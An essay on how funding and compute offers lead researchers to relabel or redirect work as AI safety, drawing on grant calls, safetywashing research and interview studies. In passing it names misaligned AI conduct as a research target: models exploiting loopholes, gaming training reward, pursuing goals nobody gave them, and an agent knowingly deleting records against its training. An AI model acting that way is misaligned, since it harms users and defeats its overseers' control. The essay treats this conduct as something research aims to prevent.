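# How grant and compute access shape the framing of AI safety research

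## What it means to relabel research as AI safety

AI safety is research on preventing or reducing harm from artificial intelligence. Researchers study, for example, how to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon, or how to keep control of systems that act without supervision. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who saw highly capable machines as a threat to human existence. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned that concern into a technical agenda, with problems such as unwanted side effects and systems that find loopholes in their instructions. Governments, AI companies and philanthropies now fund this work.

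Researchers can respond to a funder's stated priorities by changing their work or by relabelling it, which means changing only how they describe it. A team that makes AI systems more powerful might call its project safety research because a funder has money for safety, and a safety team might stop using the word "safety" when it goes out of favour.

Computing power matters as much as money in this field, because a researcher who cannot run a large model cannot experiment on it, however large the grant. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), safety research inside AI companies competes with capability research and paying customers for the same chips. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes these chips as "a single, fungible pool".

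### Capabilities, safety, and work that is both

Capabilities work is research whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, such as answer harder questions or finish a long programming job alone. Safety work is research meant to reduce harm from AI systems by more than greater capability alone would. Without that condition, nearly every advance in AI would count as safety work, because a more capable model makes fewer careless mistakes and some of those mistakes hurt people.

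*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives examples of methods that improve both safety and capability. Pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, makes models both more accurate and more robust. Training a model on users' preferences, which some researchers describe as teaching it "human values", can make it more capable in general, because users prefer smarter models. Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted anyone who claims a safety advance to also measure its effect on general ability and show that the balance between safety and capability had improved.

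Dual-use work is research that advances both safety and capabilities. A common example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) cites interpretability to support the view that capability research can't be cleanly separated from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. "Dual-use" also has an older sense, technology open to misuse, and *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) uses it that way.

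A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that current models are overconfident on average. They call this a risk that goes to "the very heart of the usefulness of AI".

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested the same weakness in an economic setting. They offered each model nine coding contracts in sequence, each earning a dollar for success and losing a dollar for failure. They chose contracts so that the model could complete about half, which meant that accepting them all would earn nothing on average. All the models overestimated their chances of success. Some, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, learned from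 failure to decline more contracts and began to make a profit, while GPT 4.1 hardly changed.

A capabilities researcher can describe this as work on agents that earn more, while a safety researcher can describe it as work on agents that hold back when a mistake would be damaging. Barkan and colleagues suggest that an agent that foresees its own failures is also a better tool for crime, because a failed cyberattack can expose the attacker. They also think that models' poor self-knowledge currently limits some of the risk from misaligned systems. Better calibration could therefore lower or raise the risk of harm, and anyone who calls such a project safety research is betting that it will do more to lower it.

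The choice of measure can also change the answer. One common measure, RMS calibration error, captures only the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Another, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and the actual outcomes, so it reflects accuracy as well as calibration. In the score's simplest form, where lower is better, a model that is 70 percent confident in every answer and right 70 percent of the time scores 0.21, even though it is perfectly calibrated. A model that is certain of every answer but right 90 percent of the time gets a better score, 0.10, despite being overconfident.

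An overconfident model can get a better Brier score than a well-calibrated one because it is more accurate. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), named for the practice of presenting work as safety progress when it does little for safety in particular, found this pattern in chat models. The Brier score had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy, against 20.1 percent for RMS calibration error. The paper accepts the Brier score for comparing calibration techniques on a single model. A team that uses it to compare an old model with a new one may be showing little more than that the new one is more accurate.

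### The dispute over what AI safety covers

Researchers disagree about which harms AI safety covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a very broad definition, which they call the Safety Conception. It counts a project as AI safety if and only if the project aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. On this view, research on biased algorithms or privacy breaches is as much AI safety as research on machines that escape human control.

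They contrast this with two narrower ideas that they find in the field's writings. On the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety deals only or mainly with disasters that future systems might cause. On the Engineering Conception, AI safety consists of projects that use the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is. The Engineering Conception would exclude philosophical work on why an intelligent machine might seek power, and most proposals for regulation.

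The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have. They argue that a good concept should explain why typical safety projects belong together and should help to reduce harm. They point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learned from, so a boundary that includes one in the field and excludes the other hides a common cause. They also argue that a field will prevent more harm if it ranks projects purely by expected harm reduction than if it rules some out in advance.

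One worry is that such a broad field would neglect catastrophic risk. Proponents of a broad field reply that work on catastrophic risk will still come first if it would do the most to reduce harm. This depends heavily on whether funders can compare a study of biased lending with a study of machine takeover on one scale, and it is not clear that anyone can do this well.

Ren and colleagues would instead limit the field to research goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". Bias research would mostly qualify, because scores on the main bias tests they examined correlated only weakly with general ability. Much of scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise models that know more than their supervisors, might not, because scores on the usual tests there correlate strongly with general ability.

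*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes the two fields by the cause of harm, assigning unintended harm to safety and deliberate attacks to security. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which international experts prepared for governments, includes both malicious misuse and malfunction under safety in its glossary. But it covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, and leaves out the bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harms that the 2025 edition discussed.

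Relabelling depends most on whether a definition classifies research by its aims or its effects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini classify projects by aim. A funder usually learns about aims from what researchers write, so a new introduction can make an old project look like safety work. Ren and colleagues classify research by measured effect. Rewriting a paper doesn't change the correlation they measure, but choosing a different test can, as the two calibration measures show.

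Harding and Kirk-Giannini recognize part of this problem. They note that two papers could report similar experiments while only one frames its contribution in terms of future systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, that framing decides which paper counts as safety research. They want safety funders to be open to research without this framing, which would also remove one reason for researchers to add it for show.

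### Four responses to a funder's priority

*Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (Laudel, 2023) sorts these responses into attempts to change the resources around researchers, strategies for acquiring resources, strategies for using them, and changes to the content of the research. For understanding relabeling, it is more useful to separate changes to the research from changes to how it is described.

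A university group is training a coding agent to predict, before it starts a task, whether it will succeed. The group says it wants the agent to complete a larger share of its tasks by handing a person the ones it will probably fail and spending its time on the rest. A foundation then announces grants for research on human oversight of autonomous AI.

The group may choose redirection, which means changing the work itself to fit what the funder wants. It stops measuring how many tasks the agent completes and builds new tasks in which a wrong step would delete a company's records, then looks for the rare cases in which the agent takes that step with full confidence. The new experiments also have to produce a different kind of evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment research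 has to demonstrate what a system cannot be made to do. By that standard, the group learns more from the 0.1 percent of cases that failed than from a score of 99.9 percent. Redirection is also familiar in other fields. *The Way We Ask for Money* (Serrano Velarde, 2018) cites evidence that researchers in competitive funding systems tend to adapt their agendas to funding programmes.

A group relabels its research as AI safety when it keeps the same training runs, data and measures but rewrites the introduction to present the work as safety research. For example, it might describe an agent that skips hopeless tasks as one that recognises its limits and defers to human judgement. Ren and colleagues name the pursuit of grants as one of three sources of safetywashing. They argue that researchers have an incentive to present capabilities advances in terms that appeal to grantmakers. The incentive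 is plausible, but they studied models' test scores, not grant applications, so they offer no estimate of how often it leads researchers to relabel their work.

If the group had instead always wanted agents to stop and ask a person before doing damage, and had said so in every earlier proposal, it would send the foundation the same text it would send any other funder. The foundation would be selecting people who already do the work it wants, without changing the work or how they describe it. A funder can fill a whole programme with safety research by selection alone. The money still has an effect, because it lets the group do more of that work.

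The group may also read the announcement and not apply, perhaps because it has industry money or thinks talk of oversight is overblown. The foundation will have no record of this, but the choice affects who is in the applicant pool, and researchers who study only successful applicants will miss it.

Real groups mix these responses. The most likely outcome for this one may be a little redirection and a lot of relabelling. Its proposal would spend a tenth of the budget on a single new experiment on deleted records, and the introduction would make that experiment sound like the point of the whole project.

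### The reverse case

Researchers can also relabel safety work as something else. Suppose the group did set out to prevent damage by autonomous agents, but its government funder now favors economic growth and national security. The group could present the same experiments as research on reliability, which the glossary by Bengio and colleagues defines as a system consistently performing its intended function under the conditions it was designed for. An agent that correctly identifies which jobs it can do fits that definition well enough. The security label would fit less well, since the glossary reserves the word for resilience to technical interference. To justify that label, the group would have to run a new experiment testing whether an attacker can make the agent falsely confident.

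Institutions have changed labels too. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute, a state body that evaluates advanced models, became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced the new name and a new team on criminal misuse. UKAuthority quoted the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as saying that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's existing focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

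Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* described the same announcement as the end of the institute's attention to bias and free speech. The renaming was close to pure relabelling if Kyle was right, but came with a change in the institute's work if Computing was right. Both were describing future work, so neither statement can settle the matter. The United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year, and Carvao (2025) argued that there too the new name marked a real change of priorities.

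### What a finding of relabelling must show

Relabelling need not be dishonest. Every sentence in the coding group's new introduction could be true, because an agent that predicts its failures finishes more tasks and also gives people a chance to step in. The group has chosen to emphasize the benefit that suits the reader.

Scientists were relabeling their research long before AI safety had funders. *The Idea of 'Basic Research' in Language and Practice* (Calvert, 2004) draws on interviews with British and American scientists and policy-makers, and finds six definitions of "basic research" in use. A later Calvert paper, based on conversations with 49 researchers and policy-makers, is described in Science|Business' *Yes, but what do you mean by basic research?* In that paper, the term has "a flexible repertoire of characteristics" that people draw on selectively to protect their interests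 and ideals. Umbrella terms such as nanotechnology, which link many kinds of research to one policy goal, give the same freedom. Funders still have reason to care whether descriptions are true, since a foundation that wants new research on oversight could otherwise end up paying for the old coding project.

Because relabelling can be honest, catching someone in a false statement is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish it. A finding of relabelling has to show three things:

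- **The description changed.** There must be two accounts of one project, from different dates or for different readers. The papers by Michael and colleagues and by Barkan and colleagues differ in emphasis, but they report different experiments by different teams, so the contrast between them is no evidence of relabelling.
- **The work did not change.** The experiments, data and measures have to be the same under both descriptions. If the coding group really did build the tests with the deleted records, part of what looks like relabelling is redirection.
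- **The funding caused the change.** The group would have kept its old description had the money not been on offer. People also change their vocabulary because a topic becomes fashionable, because a journal's reviewer asks them to, or because they have come to believe that their work bears on a danger they used to ignore.

The British institute meets the first of these conditions on the public record. Its funder chose the new name, so the cause is fairly clear, and the dispute is over whether the work stayed the same. The cause is usually harder to establish for a university group, because a foundation that announces a priority is often responding to the same events that changed the researchers' minds.

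## What funders and compute providers ask for

Researchers gain from calling a project safety research only if someone offers more funding or computing for it under that name than under another. Calls for proposals and grant terms are the most direct record of these offers. They show how much was available and what applicants had to write or do to get it.

### The US research computing pilot

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US programme that gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and AI models. It grew out of President Biden's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and began as a pilot in January 2024. According to the National Science Foundation, which leads it, ten other federal agencies and many outside organisations joined as partners.

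The first call offered time on government-funded supercomputers, with a deadline of March 1, 2024. The NAIRR Pilot organisers put "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" first and said they would consider other fields, such as healthcare, the environment and AI education, "secondarily". They gave five examples of suitable aims:

- testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI systems
- improving the accuracy, validity and reliability of models while controlling bias
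- making models easier to interpret and better at protecting privacy
- making models less vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone crafts an input to make a model fail
- finding better ways to assure that a model fits societal values and obeys safety guarantees

Much ordinary machine learning research would meet the second aim, since a paper that proposes a better model usually reports higher accuracy. The university group from the previous section, which wants its coding agent to complete a larger share of its tasks, could have applied under this aim with its original experiments and, apart from a sentence on bias, its original introduction.

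Such broad wording gives applicants less need to relabel their work. It also lets the funder relabel it, because officials can count accuracy research as trustworthy AI even if no one exaggerated a description. An investigator who looked only for exaggerated proposals would miss this and overestimate how much safety work the programme paid for.

Applicants still had a reason to stress the theme. Fit with the theme was listed first among six review criteria, ahead of others such as feasibility and the team's experience, although the organisers published no weights. Requests could be up to three pages long, and the first section had to describe how the work "contributes to the thematic focus area", even if the applicant was a crop scientist.

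Successful teams had six months to finish their projects. They had to send the organisers two short updates and a three-page final report, and make their results open and publishable. Nobody asked them to measure whether the project had reduced a risk or how much more capable it had made a model.

The first round of the National AI Research Resource pilot supported 35 projects, 27 on NSF-funded machines and eight on Department of Energy machines. The U.S. Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) mentions studies of language model safety and security, privacy, and synthetic data that protects the people in the original records. Other teams were mapping permafrost damage from satellite images, building a large model for aquatic science, and identifying agricultural pests. In FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects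 to access National AI Research Resource*, NSF director Sethuraman Panchanathan spoke of an "unbelievable span" of ideas and applications.

A team could get compute in a safety-first round for work on crop pests. That suggests limited pressure to present such a project as safety research, but it doesn't show how limited. Measuring how much the safety theme helped an application would mean comparing success rates inside and outside it, which requires data on rejected requests. The organisers promised to post titles and abstracts only for the projects they supported.

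On May 6, 2024, the day the government announced these awards, a second call opened with a much broader scope. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists thirteen focus areas, eight cross-cutting and five tied to particular domains. One covers safety, reliability, security and privacy together. Another is creating open-source foundation models for specific applications. Foundation models are large, general models that developers adapt to many tasks. A team could now apply with the stated aim of building a more capable model for its field.

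Someone applying in both rounds would therefore have had good reason to lead with trustworthiness in February but little reason in June. The second call also lengthened projects to twelve months and moved to monthly decisions. It stays open until the pilot ends or its resources run out. The NAIRR Pilot had supported more than 340 research projects by some point after its first annual meeting in February 2025, so the safety-first cohort was at most about a tenth of the total.

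### Philanthropic grants

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, set much tighter limits. It planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months through *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which closed in April 2025, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It listed 21 research areas, marked eight as favourites and warned that three would face a high bar. The call was about misalignment, in which AI systems "might pursue goals that no one gave them and harm people in the process". A study of biased lending, which is safety research on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, would have had little chance of funding.

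Open Philanthropy also published eligibility rules for each area, some of which directly excluded capabilities work. Proposals on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules) had to address cases in which a model competently pursues a goal it should not. Cases in which the model hallucinates, misunderstands or makes a mistake did not qualify, because the funder expected developers to fix those failures anyway as they made models more capable.

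This rule nearly matches the previous section's definition of safety work, and it would have excluded the coding group. An agent that takes on a job it can't finish has made an honest mistake, and a new introduction about human oversight wouldn't change that. To qualify, the group would have needed different experiments, perhaps on an agent that knowingly deletes records after its developer has trained it not to.

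For research on "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, Open Philanthropy wanted evidence that an attacker with full access to the model's internals could not recover the knowledge. It preferred a test in which the attacker trains the model on some of the removed facts and checks whether others return. If they do, unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge. In research on the "psychology" of language models, Open Philanthropy would fund studies of motives and decisions, but not of how models learn new skills, understand language or interpret images.

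Rules like these make relabelling harder, because an applicant has to satisfy them with experiments as well as words, but they don't rule it out. One of the 21 areas, "externalizing reasoning", sought ways to train a model that is weak when it answers at once but much stronger when it writes out long chains of thought. The safety argument is that people can read written reasoning. But a company that only wanted better answers might commission very similar research, and a rule about which failures count doesn't distinguish the two.

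The application process also rewarded framing to some extent. The first step was a 300-word expression of interest, which gave reviewers little beyond the applicant's own description. Open Philanthropy then reserved the right to ask applicants to connect their proposals to its motivations. It wanted newcomers, including people who had "barely thought about" the topics, and noted with approval that many researchers had already switched into safety. It was openly trying to redirect people, so new vocabulary in a newcomer's proposal may simply show that the call had drawn them into safety research.

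Public calls account for only part of the funding. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160 million, four times the planned budget of the whole 2025 call, to Resolution, a nonprofit founded the month before. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

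Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up theoretical work on alignment, alongside small and medium-sized experiments. It said there would be "no large training runs", which rules out the most obvious way of advancing capabilities with a grant of this size, but a small experiment can also turn up a better way to train models. Under Resolution's stated purpose, evidence of why alignment is hard would also count as a result.

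When people negotiate a grant in conversation, there is no public list of criteria to compare with the proposal. Such grants may be common. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and that together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some of their work is thinking up new grants and finding founders to run them, which is closer to selection than to a competition in which a well-written proposal wins.

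Because there are so few grantmakers, one grantmaker's theory of the danger from AI can matter a good deal to an applicant. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* asks for technical work ambitious enough that it might apply even to strongly superintelligent systems. Much of the testing of current models that Open Philanthropy asked for would probably not meet that standard as written. A team applying to both funders would have to emphasise different things to each, even if it was sincere with both.

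The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* is the call that most plainly invites applicants to add a safety rationale. The institute, a Californian nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, offers money, office space and computing, with typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000 and a deadline of October 31, 2026. The call's topics include AI governance, but also automated nanotechnology, whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a brain as software) and biostasis, which aims to preserve living tissue or whole bodies for later revival. Its evaluation criteria include how far a project can reduce existential risks from AI.

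Someone who wants to preserve tissue therefore has a reason to write a paragraph about AI catastrophe. Some applicants will have believed for years that the two are connected, as Foresight evidently does. Others will work out the connection only when they apply, and their paragraphs could look much the same as those of the first group.

### Credits and computing from companies

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sells access to Tinker, a service for training existing models further on customers' own data. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and alter. The list of suggested topics, which was "non-exhaustive on purpose", included safeguards that survive later tampering and ways to detect when a model games its training reward.

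In one suggestion on dual-use work, Thinking Machines asks whether training can make a model better at defending computers while improving its ability to attack them as little as possible, and proposes measuring both gains. The project is meant to advance a capability, and the difference between the two gains is what makes it safety work. Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly wanted safety claims to include a measurement of general ability. Thinking Machines proposes the comparison for this topic but doesn't require it for the others.

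The selection criteria are looser. Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grants* says reviewers will consider how directly a proposal addresses "important problems in model safety", but doesn't define the phrase. They will also consider whether the project is feasible and whether its method is simple and general. Proposals for new evaluations must show that their metrics measure what they claim to, which gives some protection against safety scores that actually measure general ability. Applicants describe the whole project in one page.

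Thinking Machines Lab restricts publication more than NAIRR does. Under its *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), researchers own their papers and data, and the company encourages them to publish under an open licence. But they need its written approval before publishing anything that uses its materials or refers to it. A paper that describes its training methods would normally have to mention Tinker, so the approval requirement could cover most of the work the grants produce. The terms don't specify the grounds on which the company may refuse approval.

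Grant holders also give Thinking Machines Lab a permanent licence to use their results for any legal purpose, including to train and improve its products. The company can therefore use a method that makes models both safer and more useful in what it sells. It has a particular interest in this research because it releases open-weight models. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that openness can be safe if models and the defences around them are ready, and counts collaboration with safety researchers as part of getting ready. Findings that safeguards hold up would support this argument, but the grant announcement also invites results that show what such safeguards can't achieve.

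The same company's other programmes give a rough idea of how much the safety label affects funding there. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* announcement offers general research credits starting at $5,000, so researchers with an ordinary project on training models might gain by presenting it as safety research. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) offered $100,000, plus $25,000 in credits, for research on how people and AI systems work together in real time. One of its suggested topics was how a person can follow and steer an agent during a long task. Many safety researchers would call that human oversight, but they could have received more funding in the spring of 2026 by presenting it as interactivity research.

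In October 2026, Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, announced a gift of computing worth $50 million a year for five years for research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents. The gift is computing capacity rather than cash, and Nvidia had not yet settled which cloud firms would provide it or on what terms, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026) reported that most of it would go to the wider research community, with a portion for Imperial College London and two new laboratories, BOLD and SOFAIR.

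The two laboratories have broader aims than safety. BOLD, led by the University of Oxford, works on systems that learn, adapt and operate alongside people. SOFAIR, under University College London, explores new open-source designs for AI. Learning, adaptation and model design are standard subjects of capabilities research. The laboratories may well use Nvidia's computing to start separate safety projects. *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (The News International, 2026) describes a focus on the security of large models and the safety of robots. But the laboratories could also run the research they had already planned and report it as a result of the safety donation.

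Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AI capability and safety must advance together". According to *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026), an article in Imperial's student newspaper, the college has given no details of the projects or departments that will benefit. Until the recipients publish project lists, "$250 million for AI safety" describes only the donor's purpose.

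OpenAI and Anthropic run smaller programs that let outside researchers query their models for free. OpenAI has offered up to $1,000 in credits through its Researcher Access Program for studies of the responsible use of AI. Anthropic has asked for work on safety and alignment through its External Researcher Access Program. Both companies also contributed resources to the second NAIRR round.

The form of these gifts may restrict research more than their wording does. Researchers can use credits for querying a finished model to test how it behaves or build an agent around it, but not to train a new model from scratch. Tinker credits allow further training of existing models. Researchers can use time on a large cluster for almost anything, so whoever provides it has to rely on the recipient's description of the work or monitor what runs on the machines. On that reasoning, the Nvidia gift needs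 the strictest terms of these gifts, but its terms are the least settled.

### British government grants

Britain's AI Security Institute funds outside research through several channels. Its "systemic" safety grants, which offered up to £200,000 a project when they opened in 2024, funded work on protecting the social systems in which people use AI. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund that gives grants of £50,000 to £1 million for alignment research. OpenAI pledged $7.5 million to that fund in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, to support independent research on reducing the risks of misaligned AI. This kind of arrangement gives researchers some distance from a company whose products they study, because the company doesn't choose the projects alone.

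The institute has also paid for work that would count as capabilities research almost anywhere else. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call listed the institute's bounty programme for new evaluations and "agent scaffolding" among other sources of safety funding. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and carry out long tasks, and better scaffolding lets the same model do more. Evaluators need it because a dangerous model can look harmless when tested with poor scaffolding. Developers of commercial agents also need it, and could write the same code without a safety reason.

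### What the donors own

The companies have a commercial interest in the research they support. Nvidia sells more chips if governments and customers trust AI agents, and Thinking Machines and OpenAI sell the models or services that their grants help researchers study. Philanthropic money also has ties to the industry. Most of Open Philanthropy's funds have come from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Anthropic named Moskovitz among the investors in its first large funding round in 2021.

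These ties may grow. Resolution raises the possibility of an "enormous influx" of philanthropic capital from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large share of OpenAI, and from Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. If that money arrives, much of the new safety funding could come from people and institutions whose wealth depends on the companies that safety researchers study.

A financial stake in AI companies might make a donor less careful about capabilities work relabelled as safety research. A foundation without such a stake wastes its money if it funds a capabilities project by mistake, whereas a company may still get a better product. But some donors need the safety work to succeed. If Thinking Machines releases a model whose safeguards fail within a week, a paper that merely sounded like safety research will not have helped it. None of the calls and terms shows a donor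 relaxing its standards because of what it owns.

### From an offer to a response

Funders' documents can help show that the money caused the change, which is one of the three things a finding of relabelling requires. They give the date of an offer and the wording it rewarded. For example, the first NAIRR call could plausibly explain why a group started writing about "trustworthy AI" in February 2024, but it wouldn't explain why a group had been using the term since 2021.

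A funder's requirements don't show how researchers responded, because the same rule can produce several responses. When Open Philanthropy asked for experiments on competent misbehaviour, one team might have designed new ones, another might already have had them, and a third might not have applied.

Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that when the organisation looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent proposals that were ready to fund. This is weak evidence that capabilities researchers were not producing convincing safety proposals in large numbers. But he was counting only excellent proposals, so there could still have been many capabilities proposals thinly relabelled as safety work, or few applicants of any kind.

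Researchers can also influence funders. Open Philanthropy admitted that its 21 areas leaned towards subjects its evaluators already knew, and many of its example projects extend papers published before the call. When a later proposal uses the call's wording, the applicant may have copied the funder, or the funder may have taken that wording from the applicant's earlier work.

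## What scientists say they do, and the case of nanotechnology

Sociologists have mostly studied how researchers respond to offers of money by asking them. The most detailed interviews are with physicists and medical scientists rather than AI researchers. The interviews give a good idea of what researchers do to win grants, but not of how often they do it.

### Physicists and medical scientists

In *The art of getting funded* (2006), the sociologist Grit Laudel compared experimental physicists at Australian and German universities. Laudel's *The 'Quality Myth'* (2006) draws on interviews with 45 German and 21 Australian physicists, probably the same people. Funding conditions and the physicists' strategies differed between the two countries, and leading scientists adapted differently from the rest. Adapting to these conditions affected the quality of the research and how innovative it was.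 Laudel expects the same in other fields that need expensive resources and have moved from steady university funding to outside grants. Academic research on large AI models does need expensive resources.

In a later handbook chapter, Laudel sorts scientists' responses into four types, placing relabelling with the strategies for acquiring resources and redirection with the changes to content. But Laudel holds that all four types affect how scientists do their research and what it is about. For example, a group that promised a study of human oversight just to win a grant may have to write something on the subject a year later.

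For *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* (2022), Kladakis, Aagaard and Hansen interviewed ten biomedical scientists at the University of Copenhagen in autumn 2016. Five worked in an ordinary teaching department, funded by university money and small grants. The other five worked nearby in two research centres, funded mainly by ten-year grants from a private foundation with ties to a large drug company.

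Scientists in both groups said they had to frame or "twist" their research more than before to suit funders, which is relabelling or close to it. Both groups also described changes in the work itself. One department scientist switched topics more often, in search of "hits". A centre scientist who had started out "very curiosity-driven" was turning towards drugs that would be easy to sell. Others at the centres avoided risky experiments because they needed a steady supply of publications for their next funding application.

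Another centre scientist said that a group with preliminary data for ten projects will pursue those that best suit the current funding call, even if another is more interesting. No project is relabelled or redirected, but the group's mix of research changes. An AI laboratory could become a safety laboratory in this way, and comparing old and new descriptions of its projects would not reveal the change.

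The university may also have selected researchers by field. One scientist in the department said the university was recruiting people who worked in the foundations' areas of interest and pushing the rest out.

In New Zealand, interviewers spoke to 41 scientists who led projects with money from the Health Research Council, the government's main funder of health research. Six had also served on its review committees. The scientists said an application had to show that the research was feasible, that it matched the council's priorities and that the team had a strong record. Competition was so fierce, they said, that many applicants went too far in trying to show this.

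Some applicants gathered so much pilot data to prove feasibility that they had nearly finished the study before they applied. Applicants also cut their riskiest ideas, which were sometimes the most original. Two teams redirected their research to match the council's priorities. One "did the study that their criteria wanted" instead of the one it would have chosen, and the other moved a programme of basic research towards applied work after "subtle and not so subtle hints".

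Some teams named a senior colleague as the lead on an application although a junior scientist would do most of the work. This changed only how the application described the people, not how it described the research.

Safety funders could get similar results without wanting them. If reviewers insist on evidence that an experiment will work, applicants will probably propose quick tests of current models and leave out less certain ideas about systems that don't exist yet.

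One of the New Zealand scientists remembered when applicants could list aims and never address them, as long as they published something, but now the council held people to their plans. The scientists disliked this because it kept them from following up surprises. It also makes pure relabelling harder, since a team that promises new experiments has to carry them out. A programme that asks only for short reports, as the first NAIRR round did, has less control over what a team does with its award.

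Officials relabel research as well. According to *Yes, but what do you mean by basic research?*, which recounts Calvert's conversations with researchers and policy-makers, officials had moved nuclear fusion from "applied" to "basic" research. Evaluators judge applied programmes by how soon they produce something practical, so the move put off awkward questions about when there would be a power station. Nothing in the account suggests that the research itself changed.

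### How far to trust the interviews

Scientists may flatter themselves when they explain their own motives. They might describe a change of topic made for money as a widening of interests, or say their work had moved on when they had changed only the wording. The Danish interviews show how hard such answers are to interpret. All the centre scientists said they could largely do the research they wanted, yet some also said that the need for grants was pushing them towards safer work.

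Kladakis and colleagues say they can report only perceived effects and lack the biomedical expertise to judge how good the scientists' research was. They also chose an extreme case, a faculty with an unusual amount of private money.

The New Zealand interviewers approached 110 scientists, all of whom had won grants, and 41 agreed to talk. The sample leaves out researchers who won nothing, whether they refused to adapt or adapted as much as the winners did, so the interviews can't show that adapting works.

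For *Questionable research practices in competitive grant funding*, Conix, De Peuter and colleagues (2023) surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members of the main research funder in Flanders and received 704 responses. About 75 percent of applicants admitted that they had at least sometimes overstated their confidence in a proposal's predictions in the past decade, and 28 percent said they did so regularly. Applicants may have underreported the practice out of shame, and respondents were self-selected.

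Overstating confidence differs from relabelling, since an applicant could present an old calibration project as safety research and still be modest about its prospects. But the survey suggests that applicants often describe their research more favourably in proposals than they would in private. It is less clear that this helps them win funding, because respondents who admitted to more of the questionable practices in the survey did not report winning a larger share of their applications.

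Gläser and Serrano Velarde (2018) point out in *Changing Funding Arrangements and the Production of Scientific Knowledge* that most studies look at one funding programme, although researchers adapt to all the sources of money around them. Suppose an AI group gets computing time from NAIRR, model credits from a company and salaries from a foundation. Its vocabulary may be a compromise among the three, and an interviewer who asks only about the foundation will overestimate its influence. Gläser and Serrano Velarde therefore want studies that compare fields or follow researchers over time.

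One of their comparisons, computer science in Nairobi and Kampala, is closer to AI than medicine is. Computer scientists there used several kinds of foreign funding to pursue their own research agendas. The field took hold partly because it was cheap and because researchers could link its generic methods to many other fields. AI researchers can make such links just as easily, whether to medicine, defence or safety. But research on the largest models is expensive, so whoever supplies the computing has more say over the research than those foreign funders did.

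### Nanotechnology as an umbrella term

Over more than twenty years, "nanotechnology" went from a futurist's word to the name of a large public funding programme. Its most widely adopted definition is the control of matter at scales of about one to 100 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Much work in chemistry, biology and materials science already fitted that description.

Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, explain that an umbrella term starts as a fragile proposal for linking several research areas to a social concern, and becomes more stable as people build laboratories and funding schemes around it. One of their examples is "ageing research", which, unlike "biogerontology", sounds like an answer to the problems of an ageing society. The term also lets officials refer to a complicated set of issues without going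 into them.

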